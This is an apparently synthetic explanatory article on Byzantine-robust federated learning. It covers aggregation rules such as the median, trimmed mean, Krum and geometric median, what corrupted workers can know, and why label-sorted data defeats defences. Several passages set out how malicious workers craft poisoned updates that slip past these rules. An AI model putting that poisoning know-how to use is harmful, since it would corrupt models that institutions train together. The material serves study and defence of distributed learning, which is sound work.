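# Byzantine attacks in federated learning when corrupted workers know the honest data and the data is split by label

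## What does a Byzantine worker do in federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves the devices or institutions holding it. Each participant, such as a phone, hospital or bank, computes a change to the model from its own data and sends that change, instead of the data, to a central server that runs the training. Papers use "worker" and "client" interchangeably for such a participant. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phone keyboards and photo apps in mind, where the most useful data is also the data people least want to upload.

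Because the data stays private, the server cannot check whether a worker computed its update correctly, and some workers may be broken or hostile. Researchers have proposed many defences. In one standard hard test of them, experimenters sort the training images by label before dividing them among the workers, so that each honest worker holds only one or two classes, and give the corrupted workers access to all the data. This combination is hard to defend against because of what the server does with the updates and what the designers of the defences assumed about honest updates.

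### One round of training

A model is a long vector of numbers, its weights $w$. Training lowers a loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step moves the weights a little way against it. In federated learning one round goes like this:

1. The server broadcasts the current weights $w_t$ to the workers.
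2. Each worker $i$ computes the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on its own data, or on a small random batch of it.
3. Each worker sends $g_i$ to the server.
4. The server combines the $n$ gradients into one vector with an aggregation rule $F$ and takes a step of size $\eta$: $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,F(g_1,\dots,g_n)$.

In the plain version $F$ is the average, weighted by how much data each worker has. (The examples below give every worker equal weight.)

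Sending one gradient per round uses a slow connection inefficiently, so McMahan and colleagues proposed a second version, FedAvg, in which each worker takes many gradient steps on a private copy of the model, then sends its new weights to the server to be averaged. A worker with 600 images, batches of 50 and 20 passes over its data takes 240 steps. With a single local step on the full local data, the two versions are the same algorithm, because the average of $w_t - \eta g_i$ over the workers is $w_t$ minus $\eta$ times the average gradient. With more steps they differ, because after the first step each worker computes gradients at its own weights instead of the shared ones. The weights it sends therefore reflect the combined effect of all its steps on its own data.

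In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024), each worker sends the change in its weights over $K$ local steps. This change behaves roughly like an average of $K$ gradients, and the server can feed it to the same aggregation rules it would use for gradients. Here, *update* means either a gradient or a weight change.

They also point out that most work on corrupted workers simplifies the round by assuming that every worker takes part every time and takes one local step. Real systems choose a random subset of workers each round, which changes the odds. If 10% of the workers are corrupted and the server picks one worker per round, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without picking a corrupted one is $0.9^{100}$, about 3 in 100,000.

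### The Byzantine worker

The name "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where Lamport and colleagues used it in 1982 for machines that fail in arbitrary ways. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues applied it to distributed training in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). In their model, up to $f$ of the $n$ workers are Byzantine, and each of these may send the server any vector in every round. The server is reliable but has no information about which workers are Byzantine. Byzantine workers may collude, and they have access to the aggregation rule and the vectors the honest workers send.

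A Byzantine worker need not be malicious. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the same work, lists software bugs, network asynchrony and biases in local datasets among the causes, along with attackers. But a guarantee that holds for any vector must hold for the worst one, so in practice the research is about attackers who choose their vectors carefully.

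A single Byzantine worker can control the result of plain averaging. Suppose there are five workers and the model has a single weight, so each update is one number. Four honest workers send 1, 5, 6 and 8, whose mean is 5. To make the server's average −10, the Byzantine worker multiplies that target by five and subtracts the sum of the other updates, which gives $5 \times (-10) - 20 = -70$. The server then computes $(1+5+6+8-70)/5 = -10$, and the model takes a step in the wrong direction, twice as long as the correct one. The same method works for any other target. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that one Byzantine worker can force the output of any rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights, so tuning the weights of the average is no defence.

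A value of −70 among single digits would stand out. But Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) observe in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that Byzantine workers can also do significant damage with moderate values, which are hard to detect.

### Rules that replace the average

The usual remedy is to replace the average with a rule that a few extreme vectors cannot shift far, leaving the rest of the round unchanged. Four such rules appear in nearly every experiment. The same five numbers (1, 5, 6, 8 and −70, with an honest mean of 5) show how each one works.

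Yin and colleagues analysed two of them. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the ordinary median separately in each coordinate $k$ of the updates $x^1,\dots,x^n$:

$$g_k = \mathrm{median}(x^1_k,\dots,x^n_k).$$

In order, the numbers are −70, 1, 5, 6, 8, and the median is 5. That it hits the honest mean exactly is luck.

The *trimmed mean* also works coordinate by coordinate. It removes the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the set $U_k$ of those that remain:

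$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x\in U_k} x.$$

With $\beta = 1/5$, the server drops one value from each end, −70 and 8, and averages the rest to get $(1+5+6)/3 = 4$. The 8 came from an honest worker. Trimming always loses honest information in this way, because the server cuts both ends without knowing which one the attacker is at. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for such experiments, gives an example with longer vectors. Three honest workers send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and one attacker reverses the sign of the honest updates, so every coordinate it sends is negative. The trimmed result is (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), while the honest mean is (4, 5, 6).

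*Krum*, from Blanchard and colleagues, returns one of the updates it received, unchanged. Each update gets a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and the lowest score wins:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nearest } n-f-2} \lVert x^i - x^j\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{Krum} = x^{i^*} \text{ with } i^* = \arg\min_i s(i).$$

Here $n-f-2 = 2$, so Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbours of 6 are 5 and 8, so its score is $1+4=5$. The scores of 5, 8 and 1 are 10, 13 and 41, and the score of −70 is over 10,000. Krum returns 6 because it has the lowest score.

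Krum counts only the nearest neighbours because two attackers working together can defeat a rule that sums the distances to all the other updates. Suppose a fifth honest worker sends another 5, and two Byzantine workers send 95 and 20. The 95 won't be selected, but it raises the mean of all seven numbers to 20. The update closest to the mean always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server would pick the Byzantine 20. Krum with three neighbours returns 6, which has a score of 6, while the 20 has a score of 565.

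The proof for Krum requires $2f+2<n$. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change that extends the tolerance to $f<n/2$. Practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates instead of returning one. In the first example, averaging the best two gives 5.5. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

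The fourth rule, the *geometric median*, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\mathrm{GM}(x^1,\dots,x^n) = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^n \lVert z - x^i\rVert.$$

The plain average minimises the sum of *squared* distances, so a remote point can shift it a long way. The geometric median minimises the sum of the distances themselves, so each update pulls with the same strength however far away it lies. On a line the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the five numbers again give 5. In the plane, suppose three honest workers send (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) and one attacker sends (100, 100). The average is (26, 26). The geometric median is (2, 2), near the honest mean of about (1.3, 1.3), and it stays at (2, 2) if the attacker moves out to (1000, 1000). The geometric median has no closed formula, so *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade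 and Harchaoui, 2019) approximates it with a few rounds of reweighted averaging, which takes about three times as much communication as FedAvg. Later papers list this method as RFA.

All four rules need the Byzantine workers to be a minority. A majority could imitate the honest workers, and no calculation on the updates alone would tell the two groups apart.

### Why honest updates differ

The examples worked because the honest numbers lay close together, at least compared with −70. The original proofs make similar assumptions. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, and that their spread is small compared with the gradient's length, by a factor that depends on $n$ and $f$. For five workers with one of them Byzantine, the spread must be below roughly a quarter of the gradient's length. The updates 1, 5,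 6 and 8 would fail this condition, since their standard deviation is about 2.5 and their mean is 5. Krum still worked on them, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Yin and colleagues assume that all workers hold samples from the same distribution, and so do Pillutla and colleagues in their proof of convergence. Under all these assumptions, honest updates cluster around their mean, so an update far from the cluster is suspect.

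Honest updates can differ from one another for two unrelated reasons, only one of which is easy to fix. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) bounds the two separately.

*Sampling noise* arises because a worker computes its gradient on a small random batch of its data. A different batch would have given a slightly different gradient. If $\nabla f_i$ is the full gradient of worker $i$, over all its data, the bound is

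$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_i - \nabla f_i\rVert^2 \le \sigma^2.$$

*Heterogeneity* is the disagreement that remains when every worker uses all of its data, because the workers hold different data. With $\nabla f$ for the mean of the honest workers' full gradients and $\mathcal{H}$ for the set of honest workers,

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\lVert \nabla f_i - \nabla f\rVert^2 \le G^2.$$

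Some papers write $\zeta^2$ instead of $G^2$. Data is called *non-IID* ("not independent and identically distributed") when its distribution differs between workers.

Averaging over a batch of $b$ examples divides the variance of the noise by $b$. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance for a single example, the average squared distance between an honest update and the honest mean gradient is at most $\sigma^2/b + G^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 16$ and $G^2 = 4$, this bound is 20 for one example per batch and 5 for sixteen, and no batch size brings it below 4. Extra local steps have a similar effect. In the error bound of Allouah and colleagues, the part that Byzantine workers cause and that further training cannot remove is proportional to $\sigma^2/K + G^2$, where $K$ is the number of local steps. More computation by the honest workers can therefore help a defence that struggles with noise, but it does not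 help against heterogeneity. Karimireddy and colleagues make this point for data split by class, where larger batches do not make the workers' gradients more similar.

These rules can fail on heterogeneous data even with no attacker present. In an example from the same paper, an odd number of workers alternately hold −1 and +1. With five workers, three hold −1 and two hold +1, so the mean is −0.2, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return the majority value, −1. The result can be worse with vectors. If three workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each updating a part of the model that the others leave alone, the coordinate-wise median is the zero vector and the model does not change.

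When an attacker takes part, the server must also distinguish false updates from honest ones that are far from the rest. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as the central difficulty, and splitting the data by label reliably creates it.

### The datasets

Most of the experiments use small, well-known image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) uses the same format but shows ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags, which are harder to tell apart. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, each 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes (*Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference*, 2026). FEMNIST, from the *LEAF* benchmark collection (Caldas, Duddu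 and colleagues, 2018), has 805,263 images of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, divided among 3,550 workers by who wrote them.

FEMNIST is the only one of the four datasets that comes with a natural division among workers. For the others, the experimenter has to create one, and Caldas and colleagues argued in 2018 that artificial partitions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 are not a realistic model of federated data. Sorting by label is an extreme partition of this kind, so it is better read as a stress test than as a model of the data on real phones or in hospitals.

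In these tests, damage means a loss of overall accuracy, which is the share of all test images that the trained model classifies correctly. Backdoor attacks, which leave overall accuracy intact and make the model fail only on inputs the attacker has chosen, are studied separately.

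## What can corrupted workers know about honest workers' data?

A Byzantine worker may send any vector, but robust rules easily discard huge values. To do lasting damage, the attacker has to send a vector that the rule will use and that still pulls the model the wrong way, so it needs some idea of what the honest workers are sending in the same round. Researchers call an attacker *omniscient* when it already has this information, but they disagree about what the word covers. It sometimes means knowledge of the honest workers' data, sometimes of their updates, and often of the server's rule as well.

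### What an attacker can compute

Every worker receives the current weights $w_t$, so the attacker always has them. If its only other information is the data of the workers it controls, it can compute the gradients those workers would have sent if they were honest. It can then treat these gradients as a sample of the honest population and compute their mean and standard deviation for each coordinate.

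Since $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta F$, anyone who knows the step size can also compute $F$, the previous round's aggregate, from two successive broadcasts. Under plain averaging, this reveals the honest mean. In the earlier five-worker example, the aggregate was −10, so the five updates summed to −50. The Byzantine worker subtracts its own −70 and finds that the four honest updates summed to 20, a mean of 5. It learns this one round late, and under a robust rule it learns only that rule's estimate of the honest mean. The aggregate does not reveal how far apart the honest updates were.

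An attacker with the whole training set can compute the gradient over all of it. If that set is divided equally among the honest workers alone, the result is exactly $\nabla f$, the mean of their full gradients, and the attacker doesn't need to know who holds what. The attacker still can't tell from this mean how spread out the honest gradients are. Honest gradients of 1, 5, 6 and 8 have the same mean as four gradients of 5, but a false update of 2 is hard to spot in the first group and obvious in the second.

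To compute the spread of the honest gradients, the attacker also needs to know how the data is split. It can then compute each honest worker's full gradient $\nabla f_i(w_t)$, and from these the standard deviation, the largest and smallest value in every coordinate, and the worker whose gradient is furthest from the rest. In a label-sorted test, anyone with the dataset and the number of honest workers can reconstruct the split by sorting the images by label and dividing them into chunks. They may not learn which worker has which chunk, but this doesn't matter for the average, the two medians, the trimmed mean or Krum, which all ignore the order of the workers.

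Data and split together still do not determine what an honest worker sends, because the worker draws its batches at random. The attacker can draw its own batch from the same chunk, which gives an update with the right distribution but not the same update. Momentum adds a complication. In many systems a worker sends a running average of its gradients, $m_i^t = \beta m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta) g_i^t$, instead of the latest one. An attacker that has kept all the earlier broadcasts can apply the same running average to the full gradients and recover the predictable part of $m_i^t$. Only the accumulated batch noise remains unknown, and there is less of it than in a single gradient. Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*, derive its long-run variance for noise of constant variance $\sigma^2$:

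$$\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ this is $\sigma^2/19$. Their own method averages twice, which reduces it to about $\sigma^2/38$. Honest workers use momentum to help the server's defence, but it also makes their messages easier to predict for an attacker who has their data. Taking several local steps makes the messages harder to predict, because each batch the attacker guesses wrongly changes the weights at which it computes the next gradient.

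An attacker that reads the honest updates of the current round does not need to simulate them or have the honest workers' data. It can compute their exact mean and spread, including batch noise, but it must see the other messages before it sends its own. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) mentions one way this could happen: the attacker may control only the communication between the workers and the server. In a simulation, this access takes no extra effort because all the vectors are in the memory of the same program.

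An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can test its updates against that rule before sending them. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) attack Krum by starting with a large deviation, running Krum on the resulting update together with the honest ones, and halving the deviation until Krum selects the malicious update. When the attacker does not know the rule, it prepares its updates against a guessed rule, and they found that such attacks carry over to other rules to varying degrees.

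Some defences also make random choices. In *bucketing*, a method from Karimireddy and colleagues, the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and passes the group averages to a rule such as Krum. If there are 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and the server groups their updates in pairs with one left over, the false updates land in five different groups in about 63% of shuffles and in three or four groups in the rest. An attacker that knows the method but not the shuffle can simulate many shuffles and choose an update that does well on average. If it also knew the shuffle, it could fit its updates to the groups they would land in.

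### The standard set-up

The usual form of the label-sorted test comes from Karimireddy and colleagues. They sort the MNIST training images by label, cut them into as many equal chunks as there are honest workers, and give each honest worker one chunk. Byzantine workers get no chunk but can read all of them. The main experiments use 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, so each of the 20 honest workers holds 3,000 of the 60,000 images.

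Dividing the data among only the honest workers is practical because together they hold every training image. A perfect defence that ignored the Byzantine workers would therefore lose no training data, and any loss of accuracy is due to the attack or to the defence itself. If the experimenters had split the sorted data into 25 chunks, one for each worker, the five Byzantine workers could have held every image of two of the ten digits. A server that excluded them perfectly would then have trained its model without any images of those digits.

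The attackers in these experiments have more than access to the dataset. In the paper's general attack model, Byzantine workers can also collude and know the states of all the other workers. Three of the five attacks tested use this knowledge. One copies an honest worker's update, and the other two compute their vectors from statistics of the honest updates. The remaining two attacks reverse the sign of a gradient or compute it on wrong labels, so they need data but no honest updates.

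### Other threat models

Baruch and colleagues define an omniscient attacker as one that knows the data of all the other participants, and they present their own attack as *non-omniscient* because it estimates everything from the corrupted workers' data. Fang and colleagues separate what the attacker knows about the aggregation rule from what it knows about the honest workers. Their full-knowledge attacker has every worker's local data and local model, while their partial-knowledge attacker has only those of the compromised workers. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, also make this separation, and distinguish four kinds of attacker by whether they know the honest updates and whether they know the rule.

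Li and colleagues assume an attacker about as strong as possible, one that knows all workers' data, the vectors they transmit and the server's rule. They cite Baruch and colleagues for the idea of omniscience, although that paper emphasized an attack that doesn't need it. When Li and colleagues run Baruch and colleagues' attack, they compute the mean and standard deviation from the honest workers' actual messages.

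| Attacker in | Honest workers' data | Honest updates of the round | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch and colleagues | no | no, estimated | not needed |
| Fang and colleagues, partial | no | no, estimated | known or guessed |
| Fang and colleagues, full | yes | yes | known or guessed |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | not a separate question | known or not | known or not |
| Karimireddy and colleagues | yes | yes | not specified |
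| Li and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |

The meaning of "partial knowledge" also varies between papers. *XFED* (2026) uses it much as Fang and colleagues do, to mean access to the adversarial workers only. *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* (2021) also counts knowledge of the aggregation rule as part of it, and adds a lower level called "no knowledge". In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025), where honest workers randomise their updates before sending them, a partial-knowledge attacker knows how many honest workers there are but not what they send. If the attacker in this paper doesn't know that number either, it cannot feasibly estimate the overall loss and uses the losses of its own workers instead. Defences said to withstand "an attacker with partial knowledge" have therefore faced quite different attackers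 in different papers.

### Why the data matters more when each worker has one class

If all workers draw their data from the same distribution, an attacker gains little from knowing the honest workers' data. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker controlling a representative portion of the workers can estimate the mean and standard deviation of all the updates from those workers' own updates. With twelve corrupted workers, the variance of the estimated mean is a twelfth of the variance of one worker's update, and larger batches reduce it further. On CIFAR-10 in 2019, the model's accuracy was 59.6% without an attack. With a fifth of the workers corrupted, an attack using such estimates cut that accuracy by about two thirds under Krum and by 45% under a version of the trimmed mean.

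That argument assumes representative data, which corrupted workers do not have when the data is sorted by label. Suppose, as a simplified case, that there are ten classes and ten honest workers, one per class, and that the gradient of worker $k$ is 1 in coordinate $k$ and 0 elsewhere. The honest mean is 0.1 in every coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If two corrupted workers hold data from the first class only, both compute the gradient (1, 0, …, 0), so they estimate a mean of 1 in the first coordinate and 0 in the others, with a standard deviation of zero everywhere. The squared error of this estimate of the mean is 0.9, nine times the squared length of the true mean, and larger batches do not reduce it.

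The estimated standard deviation of zero is the bigger problem for the attacker. Many attacks, including that of Baruch and colleagues, shift the estimated mean by a multiple of the standard deviation. Here the shift would be zero, so these two workers would send an ordinary honest gradient for their class. An attacker who knew all the data and how it was split would compute a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean gives −0.2 in every coordinate, which reverses the sign of the honest mean but is only 0.2 away from the 0 that nine of the ten honest workers send in that coordinate.

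The broadcasts help the poorly informed attacker somewhat, because they show roughly which way the model has been moving. But the attacker's estimate of the spread remains wrong, and more corrupted workers improve it only if their data adds classes the attacker lacks.

Sorting by label therefore weakens the defence, because honest updates no longer cluster, but it also weakens an attacker that has to guess what the honest workers are doing. An attacker that knows the whole dataset and how it is split doesn't have to guess, so only the defence is weakened, which is why this combination is such a hard test.

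### How much damage the extra knowledge does

Fang and colleagues compromised 20 of 100 workers and ran their attacks with both partial and full knowledge on the same systems. The table gives the share of test images that the final model misclassified.

| Data and model | Rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Krum | 14% | 72% | 80% |
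| | Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 52% |
| | Median | 13% | 19% | 29% |
| MNIST, neural network | Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
| | Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| | Median | 6% | 28% | 32% |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | Krum | 16% | 90% | 91% |
| | Trimmed mean | 10% | 26% | 28% |
| | Median | 9% | 21% | 29% |

They also tested two medical datasets, for a total of 15 combinations of data, model and rule. Full knowledge did more damage than partial knowledge in 13 of them and the same in two. The size of the gain depends heavily on the rule. It is small against Krum, where partial knowledge adds 64 points of error and full knowledge adds 66 on MNIST with a neural network. Against the trimmed mean with logistic regression, partial knowledge adds 11 points and full knowledge adds 40.

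One possible reason is that Krum returns a single update, so the attack succeeds once Krum picks one of the attacker's updates. The damage to a trimmed mean, however, depends on where the honest extremes lie, and a partial-knowledge attacker has to guess them. Fang and colleagues' attacker assumes that the honest values follow a bell curve and sends values three to four standard deviations from the estimated mean. With 80 honest workers, such a value lies beyond all the honest ones with a probability of 0.898 to 0.998, if the assumption holds and the attacker has estimated the mean and standard deviation correctly.

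These figures cannot be applied to the label-sorted case, because the data was only partly sorted. The experimenters divided the workers into as many groups as there are classes and sent each image to the group for its class with probability 0.5, so a compromised worker could still see images from other classes. With probability 1, each group would hold a single class, and the bell-curve estimate would have the zero-spread problem described above. A larger gap seems likely in that case, but the table does not measure it. The table also does not isolate the value of knowing the honest workers' data, because the full-knowledge attacker has their local models too.

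### Where the knowledge could come from

The simplest way for an attacker to get the honest workers' data is to download it, if it comes from a public dataset. Similar images may also be enough. Suppose an attacker collects 3,000 other pictures of the digit 7 and uses them in place of an honest worker's 3,000. If $v$ is the variance of the gradient for a single image, the two average gradients differ by about $v/1500$ in expected squared distance. An honest worker's own batch of 32 images adds noise of $v/32$, which is nearly fifty times as much. This comparison stops holding once the model has memorised its training set, because gradients on new images then differ from those on the training images. Until then, an attacker with examples of every class and a good guess about which worker holds which class can do almost as well as one with the real data.

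Public data is the easiest explanation for an attacker that knows all the honest data, but it would also help the server, which undermines the assumption that the server sees only updates. Karimireddy and colleagues note that earlier methods overcome differences between workers when the server has the entire training set, as in volunteer computing or training on a public cloud, but do not apply to standard federated learning. For the attacker to know more than the server, the data would have to reach it some other way, such as through a breach, an insider, or a company that had previously handled several participants' records.

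Other researchers have studied attackers that know nothing about the honest workers. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *PoisonedFL*, describe two main limitations of existing attacks: they need honest workers' updates or data, and they do less damage than they could when the server uses a defence. Xie and colleagues attribute the second limitation to inconsistency over time. The malicious workers agree with one another within a round, but their effects partly cancel from one round to the next. If that is right, better knowledge of the current round would not by itself stop an attack's direction from changing between rounds.

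### Is such an attacker realistic?

Fang and colleagues concede that full knowledge has limited applicability in practice, because the training data is spread over many devices. They use it to estimate an upper bound on the threat from their attacks. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues go further in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), arguing that research on poisoning attacks has relied on threat models that do not fit production systems. They argue that federated learning is highly robust under realistic threat models, even with simple defences that add little overhead.

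The usual reason for assuming that corrupted workers know the honest data is that a guarantee has to cover the worst case. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) builds on a robustness condition that limits an aggregation rule's error for any set of vectors and any choice of which workers are honest, regardless of what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows less has a harder time finding a harmful vector, but the vector still exists. A guarantee that held only against attackers with limited knowledge would need a reliable limit on what they can find out, and the server has no way to check one.

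That reply is convincing for theorems but much less so for experiments. An experiment with an omniscient attacker tests only one attack, and a defence that survives it may still fail against a better one. Fang and colleagues say that their attack on Krum uses approximations that may make it weaker than the best possible attack, so their upper bound applies only to their own attacks in that setting. Conversely, a defence that fails against an omniscient attacker may work well against the attackers it is likely to face.

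These tests also set the server's aggregation rule using the number of corrupted workers, which a real service provider would have to guess. Fang and colleagues assume that the provider knows how many workers the attacker controls and sets the rule's parameters to match. Karimireddy and colleagues likewise set the trimmed mean to remove as many values from each end as there are Byzantine workers. If the provider guessed too low, some false values would survive the trimming. If it guessed too high, the rule would discard more honest values, which may come from the only updates that carry a particular class when the data is sorted by label.

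## How does sorting data by label make honest workers disagree?

A rule that discards unusual updates loses little if every honest update resembles many others. When the data is sorted by label, few honest updates do, because each honest worker trains on one or two classes and its gradient contains almost no information about the other classes.

### The label-sorted split

In their standard set-up, Karimireddy and colleagues sort the MNIST training set by label and give each of the 20 honest workers 3,000 consecutive images. They then shuffle each worker's images, which changes only the order in which the worker sees them. MNIST has about 6,000 images of each digit, so about two workers hold each digit. The counts vary, from 6,742 ones to 5,421 fives, so some workers get two digits. The fifth worker, for instance, gets the last 665 ones and the first 2,335 twos. Eleven workers end up with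 a single digit and nine with two.

Adding workers does not make the split less severe. Karimireddy and colleagues also ran a test with 53 workers, five of them Byzantine. Each of the 48 honest workers has 1,250 images, and nearly five workers hold each class, which is still only a tenth of the honest workers. The split is less severe with very few workers. With five honest workers, each would hold two or three digits.

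### From labels to gradients

Logistic regression, the simplest model in these experiments, has one weight $w_{c,k}$ for every pair of a class $c$ and a pixel $k$. It gives each class a score $z_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}x_k$, where $x_k$ is the brightness of pixel $k$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

For an image whose true class is $t$, the loss is $-\log p_t$, which equals $-z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to $z_c$ is $p_c$, minus 1 if $c$ is the true class. Raising $w_{c,k}$ by one unit raises $z_c$ by $x_k$, so

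$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_{c,k}} = (p_c - y_c)\,x_k,$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The gradient is the predicted probability minus the label, times the input. A neural network with a softmax output has the same gradient in its last layer, with the outputs of the previous layer in place of the pixels.

Suppose one pixel has the value 1 in every image of a seven and 0 in every other image. This pixel identifies sevens perfectly, so the model should raise the weight connecting it to the class "seven". An untrained model gives every class a probability of 0.1. The two workers that hold sevens therefore compute a gradient of $(0.1-1)\times 1 = -0.9$ for this weight, and the other 18 compute 0 because the pixel is 0 in all their images. The mean is −0.09. Since training moves weights against the gradient, averaging raises the weight a little in every round,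 and the model learns to recognise sevens.

The coordinate-wise median of two values of −0.9 and eighteen zeros is 0, so the weight never changes. The median therefore discards the information that identifies the class. A trimmed mean that drops two or more values from each end also returns 0.

The median makes a different error for an input that has the value 1 in every image, such as the constant input that many models include. For the class "seven", two workers send −0.9 and eighteen send 0.1. The mean is 0, which is correct because an input that never varies gives no information about the digit. The median is 0.1. This error is harmless as long as the classes are equally common, because the median makes the same error for all ten classes and softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

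With unequal classes the errors no longer cancel. Suppose 13 of 24 workers hold only images of zeros and the model's only input is the constant. Under averaging, the gradient for the class "zero" is $p_0 - 13/24$, so training settles when the model gives zeros a probability of 54%, their true share. The median is $p_0 - 1$, which reaches 0 only when the model assigns every image a 100% probability of being a zero. For each of the other classes the median is $p_c$, so their weights keep falling and their probabilities approach 0.

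### When every honest update is an outlier

Distance-based rules also have a problem, because the gradients of honest workers with different classes can be far apart. In a simple example, each of the ten classes has its own pixel, so the model has 100 weights. At the start of training, a worker that holds one class sends a gradient of −0.9 for the weight between its pixel and its class, 0.1 for the nine weights between that pixel and the other classes, and 0 for everything else. The squared length of this gradient is $0.81 + 9\times 0.01 = 0.9$. Workers with different classes have non-zero gradients on different weights, so their gradients are at right angles and the squared distance between them is 1.8.

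Krum receives 20 gradients, each identical to one other and equally far from the remaining 18, so all the scores tie and it picks one arbitrarily. Suppose it picks a worker with sevens. The model takes a step, recognises sevens slightly better, and the gradients of the two workers with sevens become shorter. This brings them closer to all the others, which gives them the lowest scores in the next round. Krum picks one of them again, and the model continues to learn only sevens.

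If one Byzantine worker joins and sends a vector of zeros, the squared distance from that vector to every honest gradient is 0.9, half the squared distance between honest workers with different classes. With 21 workers, Krum scores each vector by adding up the squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours, which gives the zero vector 16.2 and each honest gradient 29.7. Krum selects the vector with the lowest score, which is the zero vector, so the model does not change and the same thing happens in the next round.

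The geometric median still returns the mean in this example, because with two workers for each class, the ten pulls balance exactly there. This depends on the classes having equal numbers of workers.

Real digits share many pixels, so the gradients of real workers overlap and the rules do better than they do here. But the lengths of the updates help little in identifying the honest ones. Karimireddy and colleagues found that honest gradients on label-sorted MNIST had lengths of roughly the same order, which suggests that the workers differ mainly in direction. González and colleagues write that on highly non-IID data, robust rules can mistake honest updates for outliers and discard them, so the model learns less well.

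### Why larger batches do not help

The same failure can occur on shuffled data, but larger batches fix it. Suppose each of the 20 workers holds a random mixture of digits and computes its gradient on a single image. About two of them will draw a seven and send −0.9 for the weight on the identifying pixel. The rest will send 0, so the median is 0. With 32 images in a batch, a typical worker draws three sevens and sends about −0.084, so the median is also about −0.084, close to the correct −0.09. Karimireddy and colleagues had seen such a failure in their earlier work on IID data with batches of one image, and they note that increasing the batch size easily overcomes it.

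On sorted data, a worker that holds only sevens sends −0.9 for this weight whether its batch has one image or all 3,000, because every image it could add is another seven. The other workers send 0 for any batch size. Larger batches reduce only sampling noise, so they don't reduce this disagreement, which comes entirely from heterogeneity.

### Two ways to measure the disagreement

$G^2$ bounds the average squared distance between the honest workers' full gradients and their mean. In the example with one pixel per class, the honest gradients have an average squared length of 0.9 at the start of training, and their mean has a squared length of 0.09. The disagreement by this measure is therefore $0.9 - 0.09 = 0.81$.

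$G^2$ must be an upper bound on the disagreement at every setting of the weights, including ones that training never reaches. If the model confidently mistakes every digit for another, each gradient has a squared length of nearly 2, and the disagreement is nearly 1.8. So $G^2$ must be at least 1.8, although in ordinary training the disagreement starts at 0.81 and shrinks towards 0 as the model learns.

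For some models, no finite $G^2$ exists. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two workers who fit a line $y = wx$ by least squares, each with a single data point. The first worker has $x=1$, $y=0$, so its loss is $w^2/2$ and its gradient is $w$. The second has $x=0$, $y=1$, so its loss does not depend on $w$ and its gradient is always 0. The mean gradient is $w/2$, and the average squared distance from it is $w^2/4$, which grows without limit as $w$ moves away from 0.

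They use a wider condition, *(G, B)-gradient dissimilarity*, which comes from research on federated learning without attackers. It lets the disagreement grow with the mean gradient:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\lVert\nabla f_i(w)-\nabla f(w)\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert\nabla f(w)\rVert^2 \quad\text{for every } w.$$

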